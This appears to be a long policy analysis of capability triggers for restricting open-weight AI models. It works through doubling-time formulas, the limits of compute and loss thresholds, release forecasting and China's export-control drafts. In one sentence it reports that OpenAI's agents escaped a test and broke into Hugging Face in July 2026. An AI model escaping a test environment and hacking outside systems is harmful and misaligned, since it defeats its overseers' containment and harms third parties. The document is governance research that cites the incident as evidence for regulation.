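If the government takes longer to act than open-weight AI models take to catch up with closed ones, officials have to start work on a restriction while even the best closed models are still harmless. Unlike better ventilation, a restriction on open weights then depends on a forecast of what AI models will be able to do. Officials can decide in advance when to start by setting a trigger, a condition that starts a regulatory measure when it is met. The slower the response, the lower the capability at which the trigger has to fire.

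### Calculating the trigger level

Let T be the response time in months, counted from the day the trigger fires, and let L be the lead time of closed models over open-weight ones. Let d be the number of months the measured capability takes to double. The danger level is the capability at which the government would judge open publication unacceptable.

Suppose closed models reach the danger level at month 0. Open-weight models reach it at month L, and the measure has to be in force by then, so the trigger must fire no later than month L − T. If T is at most L, this is month 0 or later, and the government can wait until a closed model reaches the danger level. If T is longer than L, the trigger must fire T − L months before month 0. Going back d months halves the capability, so closed models will by then have reached only

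trigger level = danger level × 2<sup>−(T − L)/d</sup>.

With d = 6, L = 5 and T = 18, the government has to start responding 13 months before closed models become dangerous. Thirteen months is about 2.2 doublings, so the trigger level is 22% of the danger level. With T = 3, the government can wait until closed models reach the danger level and still have two months to spare.

A percentage trigger needs a capability scale on which doubling has a clear meaning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. AISI's simulated company network takes an expert about 20 hours to attack. If a government treated a 20-hour time horizon in hacking as the danger level, a 22% trigger would fire when closed models reached a time horizon of about four and a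 half hours.

Some test scores rise by a steady number of points instead of doubling. For these tests, the trigger is the danger level minus the points that closed models will gain in T − L months. On Epoch AI's hacking index, closed models were gaining about two points a month in 2026, or 26 points in 13 months. If the danger level were Mythos Preview's score of 165, the trigger would be 139.

### How much the doubling time matters

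Published doubling times differ by test and by period. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in December 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time for software tasks since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

Progress may have sped up since. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's models on an index of benchmarks and notes that the cause is uncertain. If time horizons had also accelerated 1.9-fold, their doubling time would shrink from 4.3 months to about 2.3. The table gives the trigger level as a share of the danger level for a lead time of five months.

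| Doubling time | T = 3 months | T = 8 months | T = 14 months | T = 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 100% | 77% | 46% | 32% |
| 6 months | 100% | 71% | 35% | 22% |
| 4.3 months | 100% | 62% | 23% | 12% |
| 2.3 months | 100% | 40% | 7% | 2% |

If the response takes 18 months, the right trigger depends heavily on the doubling time. In the 20-hour attack example, it falls from about six and a half hours of expert work in the first row to 24 minutes in the last. Leading models passed 24 minutes on METR's software tasks in 2024, so a trigger that low would already have fired, and the government should start work now. If the response takes three months, the trigger doesn't depend on the doubling time, as long as the lead time stays above three months.

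Within the range that researchers have measured, the lead time affects the trigger level less than the response time does. With a doubling time of 4.3 months and an 18-month response, extending the lead from 4 months to 7 raises the trigger level only from 10% to 17%. Shortening the response from 18 months to 8 raises it from 12% to 62%. Governments also have more control over their own procedures than over the speed of Chinese developers.

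The formula assumes steady growth, but recent growth has not been steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, before the later stages of training. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Nobody can convert this change directly into a doubling time for hacking or biology, but it is a good reason to recalculate a trigger every few months instead of writing one percentage into a statute.

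The trigger needs an extra margin for sudden jumps in capability. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. A jump of that size would leave a government that had started 13 months before the expected danger date with only six months. Adding seven months to T − L lowers the trigger in the first example from 22% to 10%.

### What a trigger can be read on

The government also has to choose what to measure. The table compares how early four signals fire before a dangerous open-weight model is published, and how each can fail.

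| Signal | How early it fires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the model is finished, if the developer reports its plans | Better methods and copying produce capable models below the line |
| Closed-model test results | About 4 to 7 months, longer if developers share internal tests | A weak test understates the model, or a jump skips the trigger level |
| Open-weight model test results | Usually after publication, unless the trigger level is set well below the danger level | The evidence is direct but late |
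| Announced release | Eleven days for Kimi K3, sometimes none | The announcement shows that weights are coming but not whether they are dangerous |

Test results from closed models best combine early warning with reliability. They measure the capability itself, and they are available before open-weight models catch up, which has so far happened within months. Officials could get these results sooner if developers had to test before release. In November 2026, California's government recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

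Open-weight results arrive later than closed ones, but a government can compensate by setting a lower threshold. The lead time then drops out of the formula, and the trigger level becomes 2<sup>−T/d</sup> of the danger level, or 12.5% for a response time T of 18 months and a doubling time d of 6 months. If the gap between open and closed models is steady, open-weight models reach 12.5% on the same day that closed models reach 22%. But officials have to extrapolate over 18 months instead of 13, so a wrong doubling time causes a larger error. If d turned out to be 4.3 months, the trigger would have been 2.3 times too high for open-weight models and 1.8 times too high for closed ones.

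Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A low trigger helps here because a four-hour task is easier to build and check than a 20-hour one.

A government could instead wait for a real incident before acting. An incident is strong evidence, but it comes late, and a narrowly worded trigger might not cover it. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its law on advanced AI, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

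### Why a compute trigger can miss

Lawmakers have often based the trigger on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test. The AI Diffusion Rule and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, both set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

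By 2026 a model could be among the best in the world without reaching a trigger set at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's addition that many used "considerably less" and reports that the count includes training after pretraining, so a trigger that counted those later stages would still have missed these models.

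A commenter replying to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If so, a compute trigger at that level would have caught the models that mattered most for a warning, but it could still miss the open-weight models that followed. The commenter guesses that new methods in 2026 roughly tripled what a developer gets from each operation. At that rate, a developer could use 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Distillation can lower the requirement further. Developers who catch up generally need less compute than those who got there first, so a threshold that fits the leaders will be too high for the developers who follow them.

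A lower compute threshold covers more models, but many of them will be harmless. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how a threshold can cover too few models or too many. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many leading ones at mathematics and programming, would almost certainly have fallen outside California's SB 1047. But as computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold eventually covers models that are far from the frontier. The state's legislators tried to limit this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

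Ball and Ramakrishnan also show that training compute is hard to define. Developers use one model to write training examples for another, restart failed runs, and may soon have models that keep learning while customers use them. A rule has to specify which of these operations count, and a developer just below the threshold has reason to argue for the narrowest definition. Training compute also doesn't measure how much better a reasoning model performs, with the same weights, when the user lets it compute for longer before answering.

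Some prefer a trigger based on a feature of the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research. This could apply before any particular model existed, but it would not show whether the developer's next model was dangerous. It suits duties to report and test better than a restriction on weights. A US law of this kind would also be hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing.

Another proposed early measure is pretraining loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor their models better. Loss reflects improved methods as well as added compute, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that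 GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

A developer could also manipulate the measured loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z, which would give it infinite loss on ordinary text. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones, so Larsen and colleagues want competent outsiders to read the training code and data. They still support a limit on loss, because companies could improve an imperfect standard once they had one.

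It makes sense to use compute, and perhaps loss, as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, which is the role NTIA gave numerical measures in 2024. The filter still needs exceptions, because some biological design tools could fall below almost any threshold set for chatbots. NTIA noted that some of these tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than a general language model.

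### Deciding when one choice is irreversible

An early trigger makes sense only if acting too late is worse than acting too soon. Economists have studied this kind of asymmetry since 1974, when two papers on irreversible decisions appeared. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* treats the problem more generally. Both papers show that a planner who compares only average benefits and costs will choose the irreversible option too often, because that comparison leaves out the value of being able to learn more before deciding. This holds even if the planner is not averse to risk.

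Take a model whose publication would bring benefits of $12 billion, with a 10% chance of enabling harm of $100 billion. Publishing now is worth

12 − 0.1 × 100 = $2 billion

on average, so it looks worthwhile. Suppose instead that the developer waits three months, which costs $1 billion in benefits, and tests meanwhile show reliably whether the model is dangerous. The developer then publishes only a safe model, and the average result is

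0.9 × 11 = $9.9 billion.

Waiting is worth $7.9 billion more than publishing immediately, even though that also has a positive expected value. If nobody learned anything in the three months, waiting would lose $1 billion.

The argument for delay therefore depends on what people can learn without publishing the weights. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not the development goes ahead. With open weights, some of it comes from publication, since outside researchers can examine and modify a model only when they have it. NTIA made this point against early restrictions. It is strongest for questions that researchers cannot answer using closed models, such as how well safeguards survive modification. But tests on closed models already show whether a model can break into a company's network, and vetted researchers can examine a new model's weights before everyone else has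 them.

Restriction can also do lasting damage. Lifting a ban doesn't give patients back a year of delayed medical research, and small companies that depended on open models may have closed by then. A ban might be hard to repeal once developers of closed models profit from it. These losses usually grow with the length of the restriction, while the harm from publishing a dangerous model can continue after everyone agrees that it was a mistake. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because developers and governments may learn that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after people have misused it.

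### When an early trigger is worth its false alarms

An early trigger will sometimes fire when no danger follows. Whether it is still worth having depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that publication would cause serious harm, H the size of that harm, q the share of it that the measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. Assume that a government that waits will be too late to prevent anything. Then acting early pays if

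p × q × H > C.

Suppose again that p is 10% and H is $100 billion, and that a temporary restriction costs $4 billion in lost benefits and prevents half of the harm. Waiting has an expected cost of $10 billion. Acting early has an expected cost of $9 billion, made up of the $4 billion in lost benefits and $5 billion in remaining expected harm. The early trigger is therefore slightly better, even though nine in ten of its alarms are false. Over ten such alarms, the government would on average impose $40 billion in costs, $36 billion of it on false alarms, and prevent $50 billion of harm.

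The advantage disappears if the restriction is less effective. q may be only 20% when a developer in another country would probably publish a similar model anyway. Acting early then costs $4 billion plus $8 billion of remaining harm, which is worse than waiting. The restriction would be justified only if the chance of harm exceeded 20%, instead of 8%. A national government therefore has to estimate how much harm its rule would prevent as carefully as it estimates the likelihood and size of the harm, which debates about open weights tend to focus on.

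The values of p and H are very uncertain, especially for biological weapons, where a single event could be enormous. People who put p at 1% and at 50% can't settle their dispute with the inequality, but they can use it to check whether their disagreement matters for a particular measure. With q at 50%, both would reject a restriction that cost $30 billion and accept one that cost $400 million.

### If-then commitments

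Holden Karnofsky argues in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who disagree about how soon models will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if that happens. An if-then commitment specifies in advance that if a model can do X, the developer or the government must do Y. Someone who expects X next year and someone who never expects it can both sign, since the second expects that Y will never be required.

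AI developers have made commitments of this kind in their safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological or chemical weapons. They also state when they will test for those capabilities and how the results affect release decisions.

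Fixing a trigger in advance mainly saves time at the decision stage. The Trump administration's four abandoned measures of 2025 show how long officials can argue without a standard for settling the matter. If officials commit to a trigger beforehand, they can have that argument when no particular company's release depends on it. Developers also know what to expect, so they can test early or plan a staged release.

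A trigger's wording has to specify who decides whether the condition is met, and on what evidence. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. In November 2026 the company determined that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on observations of current ones (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A document dated the day before had said, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about the company's direction. Acting on the forecast gave an earlier warning than waiting for a measurement would have, but outsiders can't easily check a company's expectations of its own research.

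A government could avoid part of this difficulty by using a published test and a margin calculated from the formula. For example, it could commit to start drafting a restriction when any closed model reaches a hacking time horizon of four and a half hours, as measured by AISI or its American counterpart. Officials would then only have to read the test result, because the forecast would already be built into the threshold, and anyone could examine the doubling time and response time it assumes.

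### Preparing without banning

The most serious objection to early triggers is that they restrict harmless models based on a forecast. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Two graduate students built and published a model of the same size that August, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The model was weak by later standards and the nine-month delay did little harm, but a comparable error now would affect companies like Airbnb that run parts of their business on open-weight models.

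The trigger level should be lower than the level at which a ban applies, but part of the objection treats them as the same. In the first example, the trigger fires at 22% of the danger level and the measure takes effect 18 months later. By then, open-weight models will have been above 22% for about 13 months, so a ban on everything above 22% would cover models weaker than those already in circulation. The rule should restrict only models at or near the danger level, and the trigger is set low to give officials enough time to write it.

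Much of that time can pass before anyone is restricted. Suppose that research, drafting, public comments and review take 15 of the 18 months, and that the last three cover the final decision and the 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect. The agency starts work when a closed model reaches 22% of the danger level. If growth continues as expected, closed models reach the danger level 13 months later. The agency finishes its preparations two months after that, three months before open-weight models catch up, so it can make the final decision with a dangerous closed model already available to test. If progress has stalled, or the capability turns out to be less harmful than feared, the agency can drop the draft without having blocked any releases.

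An early trigger can also start preparations that don't involve restricting weights, such as requiring closed developers to give defenders early access, paying for faster security updates in hospitals, or requiring more information from companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law meant to generate evidence about risks for later policies by having developers disclose their safety practices and letting public bodies check them. If such preparations cost $100 million and prevented 5% of the $100 billion harm, they would be worth starting when the harm had a 2% probability, a quarter of the probability needed to justify the restriction.

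Preparation does not completely remove the harm from false alarms. Officials who have stopped work on two unnecessary drafts may ignore the third warning, and investors may avoid open-weight developers as soon as an agency begins to write a restriction. An agency may also adopt a rule mainly because it has spent 15 months on it. A second condition, as specific as the first, can limit that risk by allowing the agency to issue the final rule only if a closed model has actually reached the danger level and an outside body confirms the result.

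## Forecasting the next open-weight release

An agency that has started drafting a restriction also needs an estimate of what developers will publish before it finishes. The estimate depends on four questions:

- When will the next leading model appear?
- How capable will it be?
- Will the developer publish its weights?
- If so, how long after the launch?

Past release dates help forecast when a developer will launch its next model. Tests on closed models help forecast what that model will be able to do, because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by several months. Whether the developer publishes the weights depends on its business and, for most of the leading open-weight models, on the Chinese government. How long after launch it publishes them depends mainly on the developer's habits, which have varied a good deal.

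### How often the main developers publish

DeepSeek (2026) lists its releases by date in its API documentation. The table combines the main entries from that list with release dates for large models from other developers. The intervals run only between the releases shown.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 | Median interval | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, 20 Jan; V3-0324, 25 Mar; R1-0528, 28 May; V3.1, 21 Aug; V3.2-Exp, 29 Sep; V3.2, 1 Dec | V4 preview, 24 Apr | 64 days | 144 days |
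| Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen3, 29 Apr; Qwen3-2507, 21 Jul; Qwen3-VL, 23 Sep | Qwen3.5, 16 Feb | 83 days | 146 days |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | K2, 11 Jul; K2-0905, 5 Sep; K2 Thinking, 6 Nov | K2.5, 27 Jan; K2.6, 20 Apr; K3, 27 Jul; K3.1 Pro, by 5 Nov | 82 days | 101 days |
| Z.ai (GLM) | GLM-4.5, 28 Jul; GLM-4.6, 30 Sep; GLM-4.7, 22 Dec | GLM-5, 11 Feb; GLM-5.1, 7 Apr; GLM-5.2, 16 Jun | 64 days | 83 days |
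| US companies together | Google's Gemma 3, 12 Mar; Meta's Llama 4, 5 Apr; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 5 Aug | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, 11 Mar; Google's Gemma 4, 2 Apr | 73 days | 218 days |

Each Chinese developer typically published something notable every two to three months, but the median interval is a poor guide to any particular release date. A forecaster who added DeepSeek's usual 64 days to the December 2025 release of V3.2 would have expected the next model on 3 February 2026, 80 days before it came out.

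The interval also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot's seven releases were 80 days apart on average, but its two full generations, K2 and K3, were more than a year apart. Version numbers are a poor guide to which releases a regulator should examine. GLM-5.3 is numbered like a minor update, but it nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in hacking.

A government concerned about dangerous open-weight models from any developer should count all developers' releases together. The table lists 20 releases in the ten months from July 2025 to April 2026, an average of two a month.

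### The chance of a release before the rule

A simple model turns these rates into probabilities. Suppose developers make r notable releases a month and a rule will take effect in T months. Divide the T months into n short periods, each with a chance rT/n of containing a release. The chance that none of them does is (1 − rT/n)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches e<sup>−rT</sup> as the periods get shorter. The chance of at least one release before the rule is therefore

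1 − e<sup>−rT</sup>.

With one release every three months and a rule 12 months away, rT is 4 and the chance is 98%. Most releases will be harmless, however. If only a fraction f of them crosses the danger level, the chance of at least one such release is

1 − e<sup>−frT</sup>.

If f is one in ten, this gives 33%. The table shows how the result changes with the response time and the number of developers.

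| Months until the rule | Any release, one every 3 months | Dangerous release, one every 3 months | Dangerous release, two a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 10% | 45% |
| 8 | 93% | 23% | 80% |
| 12 | 98% | 33% | 91% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 45% | 97% |

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true one. The formula also goes wrong in several ways.

The formula treats every day as equally likely to bring a release, but a developer that has just published a model needs time to build the next. If Moonshot released models at random, once every 80 days on average, nearly a third of the intervals would be shorter than 30 days. Its shortest interval was 56 days. For a single developer, the formula therefore overstates the chance of a release just after the last one and understates it when the next is overdue. It suits a large group of developers better, but they tend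 to publish close together. Z.ai and Alibaba released models five days apart just before the Lunar New Year in 2026, and Moonshot and DeepSeek four days apart that April. This clustering leaves longer gaps between releases, so a short period is more likely to pass without one than the formula suggests.

A more serious problem is that f changes. It is close to zero until closed models approach the danger level, and it may rise quickly once open-weight models catch up. Suppose that no release crosses the level in the first five months and half of them do afterwards. With one release every three months, the chance over 12 months is

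1 − e<sup>−0.5 × 7/3</sup> = 69%,

about twice the earlier figure. A rule in force within five months would face no risk at all. A regulator who estimated f from past releases, none of which had been dangerous, would have put it at zero throughout.

Officials may also be unsure of f itself, and more releases do not average out that uncertainty. Suppose they think it equally likely that one release in five will be dangerous and that none will. The average is still one in ten, but with two releases a month, the chance of at least one dangerous release in 12 months is 50%, compared with 91% if f is known to be one in ten. The chance is lower because publishing more models adds no risk if current methods cannot produce a dangerous one.

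Finally, the formula leaves out the effect of the rule itself. A developer that learns of a coming restriction has a reason to publish sooner, so a long public procedure may raise r just before the rule takes effect.

### Signals before the weights appear

Officials can use more than averages to forecast releases, because most large ones are preceded by signs. Company announcements have given the longest notice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 31 March 2025 that the company would publish an open-weight model in the coming months, and gpt-oss-120b followed 127 days later. TechNode's *DeepSeek to launch V4 in mid-July with new peak-time API pricing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek announced the official version of V4 on 29 June, after a preview in April. The official version launched 45 days after the announcement.

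Software libraries can also give advance notice of a release, because much of the work of adapting inference engines to a new design happens in public. Code for Qwen3 appeared in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, about 39 days before the weights. In January 2026, developers noticed an unknown "MODEL1" in code that DeepSeek had published and guessed that it was V4, which came out three months later. For Kimi K3, vLLM's announcement gave five days' notice. Such code can show that a model is coming and something about its structure, but not how dangerous it is. A developer can also avoid this by working with the library's maintainers in private.

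Some companies test a new model on part of their traffic. Around 20 July 2026, users noticed that DeepSeek was testing the official V4 on them. According to Wallstreetcn's *DeepSeek V4「满血版」曝光了！最快明天发布*, one blogger checked for the new version by looking at how the model's visible reasoning began. The new version opened with "I'm" or "I'll" instead of the old version's "Let me".

The most useful signal is a launch on the developer's own servers, because officials can then test the model before its weights are published. Officials had eleven days to test K3 this way, but DeepSeek published the weights of the V4 preview on launch day. In March 2025, DeepSeek uploaded the weights of V3-0324 a day before announcing the model.

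GLM-5.3 may have had the longest delay of these. Z.ai launched it in August 2026, and EconoTimes reported the publication of its weights as news on 22 October in *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). If the weights first appeared that month, officials had about two months to test the model before then. Its lag behind Mythos Preview would also be about six months when measured to the publication of the weights, compared with four months when measured to the launch.

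Regulatory filings could in principle come earlier than any of these. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. A company that plans its training runs knows well before publication that a model will reach the threshold. China has required developers to register certain exports of AI technology since October 2026, but the ministry intends to approve open-source releases almost as soon as companies file. Companies also file with the Chinese government, so other governments learn of a filing only if someone there tells them.

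| Signal | Release | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Company announces its plan | gpt-oss-120b | 127 days |
| Company announces its plan | DeepSeek V4, official version | 45 days |
| Support code in a public library | Qwen3 | About 39 days |
| Support announced by a library | Kimi K3 | 5 days |
| Test on some users | DeepSeek V4, official version | About 24 days |
| Launch on the developer's servers | Kimi K3 | 11 days |
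| Launch on the developer's servers | DeepSeek V4 preview | None |

None of these signals comes early enough for an ordinary rule, which takes about 14 months from proposal. They are useful to a government that can act within days or weeks, or that has nearly finished its preparations.

### How forecasts have turned out

DeepSeek V4 shows how unreliable release forecasts can be. Many people expected the preview around the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026 (Tech2, *China's DeepSeek 4.0 AI model finally released*, 2026). TestingCatalog reports that expected dates in February and March both slipped, and Longport's *DeepSeek V4 Shockwave* (2026) counts three delays. The preview came out on 24 April (Gordon, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, 2026). A 14 March headline on DoNews' *DeepSeekV4* page correctly gave the date as April. But after two missed dates, one correct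 month is weak evidence that the source knew more than others, because anyone who keeps predicting "next month" will eventually be right.

DeepSeek's own forecast for the official version was not much better. It predicted a mid-July launch only about two weeks beforehand. But it released the model on 13 August, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026).

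| Release | Forecast | Actual date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 preview | Press: around 17 February | 24 April | 66 days late |
| DeepSeek V4 preview | DoNews, 14 March: April | 24 April | Correct month |
| DeepSeek V4, official version | DeepSeek, 29 June: mid-July | 13 August | About 4 weeks late |
| DeepSeek V4, official version | Wallstreetcn, about 20 July: within days | 13 August | About 3 weeks late |
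| Kimi K3 weights | Moonshot's schedule: 27 or 28 July | 27 July | At most a day early |

TechNode's *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (2026) gives 27 July as the planned date for releasing K3's weights, while Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that Moonshot uploaded them a day early. Either way, the forecast was far more accurate than those for V4, probably because customers were already using K3 and Moonshot only had to publish the files, whereas DeepSeek was still working on the official V4. OpenAI's experience was closer to DeepSeek's. It postponed gpt-oss-120b in June 2025 and again in July, the second time for more safety tests, and released it on 5 August.

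In all the large errors in the table, models arrived later than forecast. Officials still cannot safely add a month to every announced date, because the record contains only releases that somebody forecast and leaves out surprises like V3-0324. An announced date is better treated as the earliest likely date for that model, and the averages above can be used for models that nobody has announced.

Betting sites such as Polymarket also take bets on when AI companies will release models. Unlike a headline, a market price gives a probability for a fixed deadline, which anyone can check afterwards. But traders read the same press reports as everyone else, and a market on the launch date covers only one of the four questions.

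Forecasts of capability are harder to check. Shortly before the official V4 came out, Wallstreetcn quoted a developer who placed it near Claude Opus 4.8 overall and close to GPT-5.6 Sol in programming. Other early users complained that the Pro version was barely better than the much smaller Flash. CAISI's lead-time estimates for V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 differed by two months, so earlier models narrow the range only a little.

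### Why companies might stop publishing weights

A forecast can be right about when a model will be released and how capable it will be, but wrong about whether its developer will publish the weights. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. Z.ai's flagship was closed in 2024, but the company later switched to publishing weights. Cheung and Wang cite a company director, Li Zixuan, who says the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the management's mind. Li also says a Chinese company has to publish weights to enter the American market, because customers there don't trust its API.

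The choice to release model weights is less settled at larger companies. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models but held back Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media described a dispute there in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted API revenue. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of an open release separately for each company, and perhaps for each model size.

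The Chinese government has its own reasons to favour open weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that publishing weights partly makes up for this shortage, since developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chip makers can adapt their hardware to them. A senior engineer at Z.ai told them that publishing the largest models adds little risk for China, because few people have the machines to run them at a dangerous scale, and the United States has stronger models anyway.

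Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk, since it could have stopped them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict future releases, because China already monitors its internet closely and the most capable models need costly hardware. The hardware argument weakens as smaller models improve. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for restrictions.

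### China's discussions of tiers

Chinese scholars have proposed a middle course. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers of basic models would only have to file with the authorities. Stronger models would go through a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would in principle keep technology that bears on national security unpublished, or share it only within a strictly controlled group. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as those that could help someone make biological weapons or find flaws in software.

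Reuters reported in July that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss similar limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), the talks covered both open and closed models, but any limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect. In *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, published that month, Gradient Flow advised businesses to stop assuming that every new Chinese model would come with weights. It expected the first real evidence to come from how the companies released their next models. Moonshot, Z.ai and others continued to publish weights.

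China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry then issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* on 16 October. The notice proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment. In the meantime, from 16 October, companies had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

The draft is much friendlier to open weights than the July reports suggested. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), said that open-source releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, so companies could export almost as soon as they filed. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry also plans to take technologies off the list as they become outdated, which would keep the controls on the most advanced ones. Xie and Huang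 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, add that installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, but offering it through an API or app would not.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises a post giving more detail on the draft from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft singles out large models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, those with more than 2 trillion parameters, and those among the ten most capable in the world. It would ban the export of large models trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. The post also said DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had already registered and obtained the right to publish their models. Neither company immediately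 confirmed this to Reuters.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Registration before exporting listed technologies | Binding since 16 October 2026 |
| Export list with 23 AI technologies and automatic licences for open-source releases | Official draft, with comments closed on 15 November |
| Registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax | Reported by an account affiliated with state media |
| Limits on foreign access to the most advanced models | Reported talks, not adopted |
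| Three tiers, with the most sensitive models kept closed | A scholar's proposal |

The evidence suggests that companies will keep publishing open-weight models in the near term. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro while the ministry was still taking comments on the draft. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode, which is well above the draft's size threshold. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns.

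The forecast is much less certain over a year or more, because Beijing can change its policy faster than other governments can write a rule. The registration duty took effect the day it was announced, and the ministry could later stop granting licences automatically. In the earlier example of two releases a month, with one in ten dangerous, the chance of a dangerous release within 12 months was 91%. If only one in five of those releases still went ahead, the chance would fall to 38%. A change in Chinese policy could therefore affect the forecast more than any improvement in predicting release dates.

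This may first become visible in hacking. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. The draft would ban the export of that technology, but only restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability searches. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can do some of this work without being built for it. If the final list defines the banned technology by what a model can do, Z.ai might not be able to publish a stronger successor. If the list covers only purpose-built attack tools, the successor could still qualify for an automatic licence.

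## Rules written in advance and emergency orders

Officials who learn of a release two weeks ahead can act on the warning only if their procedure takes less than two weeks. A legislature or agency can shorten the procedure by debating and adopting a conditional rule in advance, so that an official later only has to find that the facts meet its trigger. Alternatively, officials can issue an emergency order first and leave consultation and review until afterwards.

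### How conditional rules work

Conditional rules are an old device. The US Tariff Act of 1890 admitted sugar, coffee and some other goods duty-free, but told the president to suspend this exemption for any country that taxed American products unreasonably. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court held that Congress could let the president determine whether the condition for suspension had been met.

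A rule written in advance needs a trigger that outsiders can check, and it must name who certifies that the trigger has been met. It must also specify what changes at that point, when the measure expires and how the people it restricts can appeal.
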